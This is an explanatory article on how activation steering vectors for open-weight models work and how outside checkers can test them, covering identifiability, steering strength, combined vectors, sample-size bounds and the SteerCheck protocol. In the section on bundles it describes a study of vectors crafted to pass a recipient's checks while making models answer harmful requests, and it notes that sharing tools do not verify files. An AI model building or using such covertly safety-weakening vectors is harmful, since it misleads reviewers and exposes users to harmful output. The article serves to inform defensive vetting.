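# Third-party vetting of activation steering in open-weight models

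## What activation steering is and why outside checks matter

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations while it runs. A vector might make a chatbot flatter its user, write gloomier fiction or refuse fewer requests. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers and hobbyists publish vectors online, and other people use them with little information beyond the maker's description. Third-party vetting is a check by someone who neither made the vector nor gains from its approval.

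### Open weights, layers and activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best-known models private, and customers send text in and get text back. DeepSeek, Mistral and IBM publish weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight. According to IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counts 84 open-weight models among the 150 highest-performing language models.

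A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activation. The layer computes a result from these lists, adds it to them and passes them on. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to predict the next token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) tested steering on GPT-2-XL, an early model in which each list has 1,600 entries. Activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read the activations halfway through the stack and change them before the next layer receives them.

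### How to make a steering vector and apply it

Turner and colleagues built a steering vector from two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When they added the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

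A single pair of words differs in more than the trait of interest, and all of those differences end up in the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages over hundreds of contrastive pairs, which are matched texts with and without a trait. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, and averaging tends to remove accidental differences. Other methods exist, and some use statistics to find the direction along which the pairs differ most, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

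In symbols, let μ₊ be the mean activation over the texts with the trait and μ₋ the mean over the texts without it. The steering vector *v* and the steered activation *h′* are then

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋  and  *h′* = *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the activation the model would have had anyway and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose a toy model's activations each consist of two numbers. Two texts with the trait give (2, 1) and (4, 1), whose mean is (3, 1). Two texts without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3), whose mean is (1, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives *v* = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). If a new text's activation at that layer is (0, 2), steering at strength 0.5 adds (1, −0.5), which gives (1, 1.5). Steering at strength −0.5 would give (−1, 2.5).

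At strength 4 the same activation would land at (8, −2), far from anything the model produced for the four texts, and the later layers would receive an input unlike those the vector came from. In real models, too much strength degrades the text, which is why Panickssery and colleagues capped theirs. Within that range the effect can still be obvious. At strength 2 in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, their vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) made the model call an all-dessert diet "a great idea", and at strength −2 the model warned about sugar and fat. On Hugging Face, *gemma-3-control-vectors*, by the user gghfez, shows what a "nihilism" vector does to Google's Gemma 3 at a strength gghfez calls "too high". Asked for a short uplifting story about a girl walking home from work, the model opened with lukewarm coffee orders and vacant stares.

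To specify an intervention, one therefore needs both the vector's numbers and the configuration: the exact model version, the layer, the strength and the method, including which tokens receive the vector. The original "Love" minus "Hate" method alters a single position in the text, whereas the averaged version alters every position after the user's prompt. The vector's label can also be ambiguous. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes comparing a trait with its opposite from comparing it with its absence. A vector for "positive sentiment" could be positive minus negative or positive minus neutral, and these may point in different directions.

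### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want to change a model's behaviour either write a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, or fine-tune the model, training it further so that its weights change. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these two methods with steering by describing the model's work as a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering pushes the path sideways as it unfolds.

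Making a prompt takes almost no computation. Fine-tuning takes the most, because the computer has to work out how each weight should change, while a steering vector only requires running the model on the contrastive pairs and averaging. In 2023 Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one processor to compute a vector. Using a vector also adds little computation. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) steered a small model at all of its layers, and it produced 12% fewer tokens per second on short texts and 6% fewer on long ones.

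The files differ even more in size. A steering vector for one layer of GPT-2-XL holds 1,600 numbers, while the model holds 1.5 billion. At two bytes per number, the model takes up about 3 gigabytes and the vector about 3 kilobytes, so people can share the vector as easily as a photograph. Much fine-tuning now produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, but *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that steering methods often have a tenth as many parameters as an adapter.

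For the end user, steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning mainly in being harder to see. An operator can hide a prompt, but anyone who obtains it can read it. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weight file with the original would reveal the change. Steering leaves the weight file untouched and adds no words to the conversation. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, the operator sets the vector file, its scale and its range of layers with launch options, according to Debian's manual page. A user of a service built on it sees only the replies. Steering is also easy to undo, which Ostermann and colleagues count among its advantages. But this makes a single inspection of a running service weak evidence, because the operator can switch a vector off for the inspection and on again afterwards.

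*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, but combining the two can work better than either alone. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. The average probability the model gave to the corrigible answer was 0.57 with neither method, 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with a steering vector and 0.93 with both.

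### A current use: IBM's vLLM-Hook

Companies that serve models to many users often run them on vLLM, an open-source program built for speed. vLLM doesn't give access to activations by itself, but IBM's plug-in vLLM-Hook adds it. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that providers want to patch a misbehaving model while it runs, because taking it down for retraining disrupts everyone who depends on it. To steer a model, the operator writes a short configuration file that specifies the model, steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector. In one demonstration, the vector is the difference between activations with and without an instruction, and adding it makes the model follow instructions more closely.

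Irene Ko, one of the developers, gave IBM the example of a bank whose assistant recommends the right product 99% of the time and otherwise recommends a rival's. The bank would run the wrong answers through vLLM-Hook, find which connections inside the model seem to cause the error, and apply a fix at "almost no additional cost". The example is hypothetical, and the article reports no test of the fix. A real bank would quickly notice whether the assistant had stopped naming the rival's product, but it would need more work to find out whether the fix had also changed the 99% of answers that were already correct, for instance by making the assistant promote products more aggressively.

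### What is in a bundle, and why its numbers reveal so little

Ko and colleagues expect developers to use one another's configuration files, and people already share vectors in a similar way. They usually share a bundle, which contains a steering vector, the contrastive pairs of texts behind it and a recommended configuration. Some bundles could also carry a certificate that lets the recipient confirm that the vector follows from the texts. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) describe a careful recipient who recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tries the vector on harmless questions. They built bundles that were meant to pass all three checks but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The channels for sharing bundles offer little protection, since none of eight common steering tools verifies a file's signature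 or fingerprint, according to *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026).

To learn what a steering vector does, one has to run the model with and without it and compare the results, because the effect can't be read from the numbers. In the toy model, suppose that the first number tracked formality and the second tracked caution. The vector (2, −1) would then make answers more formal and less cautious, and the label "formal tone" would be true but incomplete. A reader could see this only because the two numbers were named, and the numbers in a real model are not. The field's working assumption is that a model represents a concept as a direction across the whole list, so there is no single entry to look up. Texts about entirely different things could also produce the same vector: means of (6, 2) and (4, 3) give (2, −1), as do the means in the example. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack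 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes shared model files in general as opaque and hard to inspect, and adds that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without touching the original weights. A steering vector can do the same with a far smaller file.

### Makers, users and third parties

The maker of a vector can test it before anyone else. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, tried their vectors at every layer and scored them on 50 held-out questions. Makers also know the pairs and the configuration better than anyone. But they mostly look for the effect they wanted, and a maker who hopes for downloads has little reason to publish a disappointing result.

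Users know what they need a vector for, which helps them notice when it does what its label promises but is wrong for the job. Xu and colleagues supply ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use. In one of their demonstrations, a model under a happiness vector is asked to comfort someone whose dog has died and calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". A user who tries such a case will spot the problem at once. But many users will not have the hardware or the test questions to look for less obvious problems, and if they all check separately, they repeat the same work.

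A third party can run the same tests on many vectors, including tests that a maker would rather skip, and publish the results for everyone. But someone must pay for the testing, the third party does not know every user's purpose, and an impartial tester can still design a bad test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that the same published vectors can get different results on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so a checker who reports only "pass" gives an incomplete result.

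Vetting a vector, which tests the vector itself, also differs from using a vector to audit a model. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) carry out such an audit in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. To see whether a model's credit ratings depend on gender, they remove explicit mentions of gender from the loan application, push the model's activations along a gender vector in both directions, and measure how far the rating moves. Across four simulated tasks (credit, court cases, college admissions and medical diagnosis), this method often revealed a dependence on protected attributes where tests that only change the text showed little. The quality of such an audit depends on the quality of its vector, so they also check that theirs leaves other relevant variables mostly unchanged.

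Any arrangement for outside checks has to settle four questions:

- Who checks? The candidates include other developers, the platforms that host vectors, public institutes and commercial auditors, and they differ in skill and in what they stand to gain.
- What do they check? At a minimum, whether the vector does what its label promises, what else it changes, and in which configuration the answer holds.
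- How does trust pass between communities? Writers of dark fiction may want the nihilism vector that a customer-service team would reject, so one community can reuse another's measurements without accepting its verdict.
- Which institutions could carry the work? Tests cost money and computing time, and a new model version can make old results obsolete, so someone has to keep paying after the first round.

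## What tests can and cannot prove about a steering vector

A checker tests a steering vector by running the steered model on a set of prompts and examining the answers. One reproducible bad answer proves that the vector can do harm. Good answers prove less, and their strength as evidence depends on how the model processes the vector and how the checker chose the prompts.

### Different vectors can produce the same behaviour

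Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would settle its value. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not identifiable. Even someone who can read and alter the activations at one layer and see every resulting output can't determine a unique vector. Doubling a vector while halving its strength has the same effect, so they treat vectors as different only if they point in different directions.

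The proof assumes that the model's calculations are smooth enough for a straight line to approximate the effect of a small change, that the prompts vary enough for different degrees of the trait to produce different activations, and that steering at the chosen layer affects the output.

Before it picks a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Let *h* be the activation and *o*(*h*) the logits that result from it. For a small change,

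*o*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + α*Jv*,

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a table of how far each logit moves when each number in the activation moves slightly. Some directions *v*₀ may leave every logit where it was, so that *Jv*₀ = 0. Mathematicians call the set of such directions the null space of *J*. Adding one of them to the steering vector gives

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*,

so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect on the output. So do *v* + 2*v*₀, *v* + 3*v*₀ and every other multiple, which makes the number of equivalent vectors infinite. If an activation has *d* numbers and the output responds to only *r* independent directions, the null space has *d* − *r* dimensions.

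Two steering vectors can produce identical answers on every tested prompt and different answers on a new one. Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers, and on the tested prompts its later layers depend only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then produce the same answers. But when a user asks about mixing two medicines, a later layer also computes 2 minus the third number, and the model gives a safety warning if the result is positive. If the third number starts at 0, the result is 2 under (1, 0, 0) and the model warns the user, but under (1, 0, 5) the result is −3 and the model gives no warning.

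The example also shows a weakness in the proof, which treats the null space of *J* as the same for every prompt even though *J* changes from prompt to prompt. To go undetected throughout a test, the extra component has to lie in the null space for every tested prompt. Each new kind of prompt can reduce the number of directions that meet this condition, so a checker gains more from varied prompts than from many similar ones. The result is also an approximation, with an error that grows with the square of the steering strength. Because a vocabulary usually has more entries than an activation has numbers, *J* might have no exact null space, only directions with very little effect.

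Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how much of the activation space is inert by recording activations on 200 prompts. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But this measures where activations usually go, and steering the model along a direction they rarely take could still have an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't proved that the rarely taken directions are the same as the inert ones.

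### What the experiments support

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on real models by making vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to score the steered answers to 100 new prompts. They measured the difference using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random additions per trait, *d* averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

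Other runs gave less clear results. With 50 random additions per trait, the average difference for sentiment rose to 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. In a further test with several kinds of prompt, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which the authors attributed to noisy classifiers. The random additions in the main test also had a length of 1, so similar scores are to be expected if the steering vector is much longer.

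The logits are more informative than the trait scores. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits a distance of 43.7 from their unsteered values. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved them another 40.9, and replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them 57.8. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the ratio of 40.9 to 57.8, or 0.71, as evidence of equivalence, but geometry alone predicts it. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length lie √2 times that length apart, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give 1/√2, or 0.71. All five Qwen ratios fall between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's account better.

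The experiments support a narrower claim than the theorem's: two vectors can have nearly the same trait score while changing the model's output in quite different ways. This is more worrying for vetting, because a checker who measures only formality would treat the two vectors as interchangeable.

Other work also undermines the idea that each concept has one vector. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all made one small Qwen model write code. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined steering vectors for 950 concepts using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of labelled features. The feature for the intended concept appeared among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, though this may partly reflect flaws in the autoencoder or its labels.

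This limits what a checker can claim, but it doesn't mean that steering fails. Venkatesh and Kurapath say explicitly that their vectors moved behaviour as intended. A test can support the claim that a vector made answers more formal on the prompts tested. But matching behaviour can't establish that it is "the model's formality vector", a claim that would justify predictions about untested prompts.

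### One vector can have different effects at different strengths

John Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) uses two experiments to challenge the field's working assumption that concepts are directions, which implies that a longer step in a direction should mean more of the concept. In the first, Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, found a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when he adds it at four different strengths. At each strength, the vector steers for only one of the tasks.

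Hewitt found this vector by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers step by step until the model produces the desired answers, rather than by averaging contrastive pairs. One objection is that a vector built to behave oddly reveals little about vectors made in the usual way. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is an odd object too, that learned vectors often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. His reply is fair as far as the hypothesis goes. For vetting, the experiment shows that such vectors exist, but not how common they are among shared ones. The possibility alone matters, because a checker who receives a file from a stranger doesn't know how the stranger made it.

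Strength can also have surprising effects in ordinary vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that as strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. They then observed the same pattern in eleven real language models. It arises because tokens compete for a fixed total probability. Suppose three candidates for the next word have weights of 100, 10 and 1, and each unit of strength multiplies the second weight by 10 and the third by 100:

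| Strength | Weights | Probability of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 10, 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 9% |

A checker who compared only strengths 0 and 2 would conclude that the vector has no effect on the second word, even though at strength 1 the word is almost four times as likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that the peak comes at different strengths for different prompts. At extreme strengths, the model's prediction depends only on the vector, whatever the prompt.

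Even the steering strength doesn't fully describe the intervention. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues for recording separately how far steering turns an activation and how much it changes the activation's length. Adding (4, 0) to the activation (0, 3) turns it by 53 degrees and increases its length from 3 to 5. Adding the same vector to (0, 30) turns it by about 8 degrees and barely changes its length. Some newer methods rotate activations by a set angle instead of adding a vector, so test results for one method don't carry over to the other.

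Approval should therefore cover a configuration, not just the vector. The model version matters as much as the strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) used the same recipe to make 36 style vectors for each of two models. The emoji vector worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the onomatopoeia vector did the reverse. A checker could approve a range of strengths after testing several points inside it, but the table above shows why testing only the two ends isn't enough.

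### Approval of two vectors does not cover their sum

People often want more than one trait, such as a formal and concise assistant, and the obvious method is to add two vectors. In Hewitt's second experiment, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either. Two honest checkers could each approve one of these vectors, and a user who combined them would get behaviour that neither checker had seen.

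Vectors made in the ordinary way also interfere with each other, but less dramatically. *ORBIT* (2026) measures the cosine of the angle between vectors for different tones of voice. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so they partly cancel out when added. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding them overshoots in the direction they share. The vectors' lengths also varied from layer to layer, and the longer vector can dominate the sum.

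Subbiah and colleagues measured how much weaker the intended traits become when steering vectors are combined. They applied vectors in pairs, using five methods in each of two models, and had a judge model score each trait from 0 to 100. The average score was 16 to 40 points lower than when vectors were used one at a time. The method with the smallest drop also pushed the text below their threshold for coherence. When they applied four vectors at once to emails and summaries, the text showed little or no sign of the intended traits under most methods.

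Nobody could test every combination in advance. A library of 50 approved vectors contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, even if each vector is used at only one strength. A more realistic rule is to treat each combination people use as a new configuration and test it separately.

### The case for trusting simple steering

Hewitt concedes that additive steering often works well in practice and that some directions may behave just as the simple picture predicts. In the experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the presence of the target concept rose smoothly with steering strength in most cases. Subbiah and colleagues got good results in both models for formal tone, bullet points and several other styles that shape a whole text.

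This record is a good reason to use steering, and it can also save a checker work. If most ordinary vectors behave smoothly, a checker can start by testing a few steering strengths and add more where the results jump. But the record is evidence about vectors in general, and a checker has to decide whether to approve a particular one. Hewitt similarly recommends that researchers rely on strong evaluations rather than trust in linearity.

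### How much a clean test result proves

A single prompt reveals little, because the same vector can work on one example and fail on the next, an instability that Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, sets out to explain. Checkers therefore need many prompts, and elementary probability gives the value of a clean result. Suppose a configuration fails on a fraction *p* of prompts and the checker draws *n* of them independently at random. The chance of seeing no failure is

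(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate were 3%, a test of 100 prompts would show no failures only about 5% of the time. A checker who sees no failures in 100 prompts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. With no failures in 300 prompts, the bound falls to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

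A test of 100 prompts will usually miss a rare fault. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the fault, the chance that 100 random prompts all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. A checker would need roughly 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A service that answers a million prompts a day would trigger it about 100 times daily.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the checker detects every failure. Ten rewordings of each of ten questions provide much less information than 100 separate questions. If a judge model misses half of all failures, 100 prompts with no detected failures support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, instead of the usual 3%.

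Sampling answers can also miss some of a vector's effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering may make certain tokens more likely but still too rare to show up in the text. If a vector makes a dangerous reply 100 times as likely, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, then 100 sampled replies will still miss it about 90% of the time. With an open-weight model, a checker can avoid part of this problem by comparing token probabilities with and without the vector, but must know which tokens to watch.

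Adding more prompts can't correct for a sample drawn from the wrong population. The bound applies only to the population the checker sampled, because the formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, and that chance may be quite different in another population. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions and then used them for summaries and emails. The vectors for second-person narration and for headed sections lost much of their effect in both models, while the vector for tweet-style writing became stronger. The researchers used different judge models in the two settings, so part of the difference may come from the judges, but *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also reports that vectors tend to work less well on prompts unlike those used to make them.

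Suppose 1% of a service's users ask medical questions and the checker's 300 prompts contain none. The vector could fail on every medical question and still pass the test. Three hundred prompts drawn at random from the service's traffic would include about three medical ones. That is enough to catch a fault that affects every medical question, but probably not one that affects a tenth of them. If medical answers matter, the checker should draw 300 medical prompts separately, which gives the 1% bound for that group. Harmful requests need a separate sample for the same reason.

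## Experiments on whether a vector does what its label says

The simplest test of a steering vector compares the model's answers with and without it and averages the change. A vector can score well on this test and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual prompts. It can also score well because of an effect other than the labelled one. For example, a vector labelled as reducing flattery might just make the model disagree with everyone.

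### How often a vector pushes the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, from 2024, was the first study to examine this prompt by prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues computed vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. This difference should grow as the strength rises if the vector works, but in several sets it shrank on almost half of the questions.

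The answer format explained part of the problem. Some vectors worked better when the trait's answer was labeled A and others when it was labeled B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. Traits that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). A poor result in one model therefore suggests that the same trait may be hard to steer in others, but there are exceptions, such as Subbiah and colleagues' emoji vector, which worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

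*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the contrastive pairs, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The tests used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of questions. All seven ways moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly the best. But about a third of the individual questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. Vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, a practical case of the non-identifiability described above.

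Braun and colleagues also found that a vector had a larger effect and fewer reversals when the activation differences from individual contrastive pairs pointed in similar directions. A checker can therefore look for low agreement between pairs as a warning sign before generating any text. With 5 to 30 pairs, vectors for the same trait varied widely from one random sample to the next, while with 200 to 500 they were nearly identical.

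One possible cause of the reversals is that a vector strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, made a vector meant to favour correct answers and applied it to questions about social bias and safety in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The vector favoured whichever answer the unsteered model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong. If a model leans towards the correct answer on 70 of 100 test questions, such a vector would improve 70 scores and worsen 30, so the average could look good even though every existing mistake got worse. Yu and colleagues tested steering in only one small model, but a checker can easily look for this pattern by reporting results separately for the questions that the unsteered model gets wrong.

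### Some traits and recipes work better than others

Most users want whole answers, but multiple-choice questions only show which letter a model prefers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had Llama 3.1 8B write free answers under vectors for 50 behaviours. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and an ordinary prompt 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but is less effective at supplying knowledge, so a checker has more reason to doubt a "Marie Curie" vector than an "agreeable" one. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results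 also varied greatly between models, with many showing no improvement.

The distance between the average activations with and without the trait did not predict which of the 50 vectors would work (correlation −0.045). This seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that vectors work better when the two groups of activations are well separated, but they measured separation relative to the scatter within each group. A large gap between averages does not separate the groups well if the activations for individual texts are scattered even more widely.

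The maker also has to choose where to read the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared the options in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing a request, and counted an answer as a success if a judge model rated it readable and on target. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model has written anything, succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that already show the behaviour.

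These percentages are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, so a user with one fixed layer and strength should expect less. The ranking still held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. Two makers could start from the same instructions and examples, give their vectors the same label and produce one strong vector and one weak one. A bundle should therefore state which token positions the maker used.

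### What a random-direction control can show

Any large enough vector disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone can change a score. A random-direction control measures how much of the effect comes from this disturbance. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised the main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

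Matching vectors by length is an imperfect control, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Random vectors are also a weak comparison, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the vector under test. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed vector is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.014 for activations of 5,000 numbers. A vector that beats random ones has an effect that unrelated vectors lack, but its label could still be wrong. For example, a vector could beat random vectors on a sycophancy test merely by making the model say "No" more often.

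### How SteerCheck tests a vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed a stricter test and applied it to an anti-sycophancy vector in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored the vector on 128 questions by how far it moved the model's logits towards the answer that doesn't flatter the user.

The testers wrote down the statistics, the thresholds, the number of comparison vectors and the rules for stopping before they saw the results. This prevents a tester from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one. They also kept records of their failed and abandoned runs.

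They then gave every vector the same disturbance budget. To measure disturbance, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, *p*, and with steering, *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If a model is split evenly between two words and steering moves it to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each vector until its average divergence on neutral prompts, which had nothing to do with sycophancy, was between 0.09 and 0.11. Because they never used the sycophancy scores for this, they couldn't favour the real vector by tuning its strength.

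The comparison vectors came in three families of 320:

- Isotropic vectors point in completely random directions.
- Main-subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They show whether any push along these directions would have done as well.
- Sign-randomised vectors come from the same contrastive pairs as the real vector, but a coin toss for each pair decides which text counts as having the trait. They keep the texts and the recipe but scramble the labels.

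To pass, the real vector had to beat each family on both its mean effect and the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile. The second measure guards against passing a vector that helps on most questions but backfires on the rest.

If *k* of *B* comparison vectors do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

A vector that beats all 320 comparison vectors in a family gets a p-value of 1/321, or 0.0031. Three families give three chances of a lucky result, so Luo and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three. The result is 0.0093, just below their threshold of 0.01. No vector could have passed an earlier screen with only 100 comparison vectors per family, because even a perfect result would have given a corrected p-value of 3/101, or about 0.03.

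### The verdict on the anti-sycophancy vector

The vector's mean effect was 4.23, and it beat two of the three families.

| Comparison family | Effect exceeded by 5% of the family | Vectors that did at least as well | Adjusted p-value for the mean | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Main-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
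| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The vector failed on the worst-case measure against all three families, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97, so the overall verdict was negative. The seventh-lowest effect was −1.50, which means the vector made the flattering answer more likely on at least seven questions.

The vector clearly had an effect beyond generic disturbance, which would not change sign when Luo and colleagues reversed the vector. The mean effect went from 4.23 to −3.90. The isotropic vectors had a mean effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. A checker who compared only the steered and unsteered models would have attributed all 4.23 to what the vector's label describes.

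### Why the sign-randomised vectors were so hard to beat

A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, which means they pointed within 60 degrees of it. Vectors with scrambled labels can overlap this much because random signs rarely split evenly. Suppose a tester tosses a coin for each of 100 contrastive pairs to decide whether to reverse it. If 55 pairs stay the right way round and 45 are reversed, the reversed pairs cancel 45 of the others, and about a tenth of the original vector survives. The individual pairs' differences from the average mostly cancel too, so the resulting vector is short. The tester then scales it up to match the disturbance budget, which also enlarges the surviving part of the original. If 55 pairs are reversed instead, the surviving part points backwards.

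More pairs don't solve the problem. Let *dᵢ* be the difference between activations for pair *i*, and let *u* be the real vector scaled to length 1. The typical size of the cosine is then approximately

*A* = rms(*dᵢ* · *u*) / rms(‖*dᵢ*‖),

where rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. *A* measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the real vector, and the number of pairs does not appear in it. For this vector *A* was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. If every pair gave the same difference, *A* would be 1. Every sign-randomised vector would then point exactly along the real vector or exactly opposite to it, and no vector could win the comparison. Consistent pairs raise *A*, and Braun and colleagues found that they also make better vectors, so the comparison is hardest for the vectors most likely to work.

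All four sign-randomised vectors that outscored the real one closely resembled it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues did not change their verdict because of this resemblance. The p-value is still valid if, without a real association with the trait, either text in a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. But the real vector's failure on this test doesn't show that unrelated vectors work equally well.

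The score can't single out one direction. Among the 960 comparison vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%.

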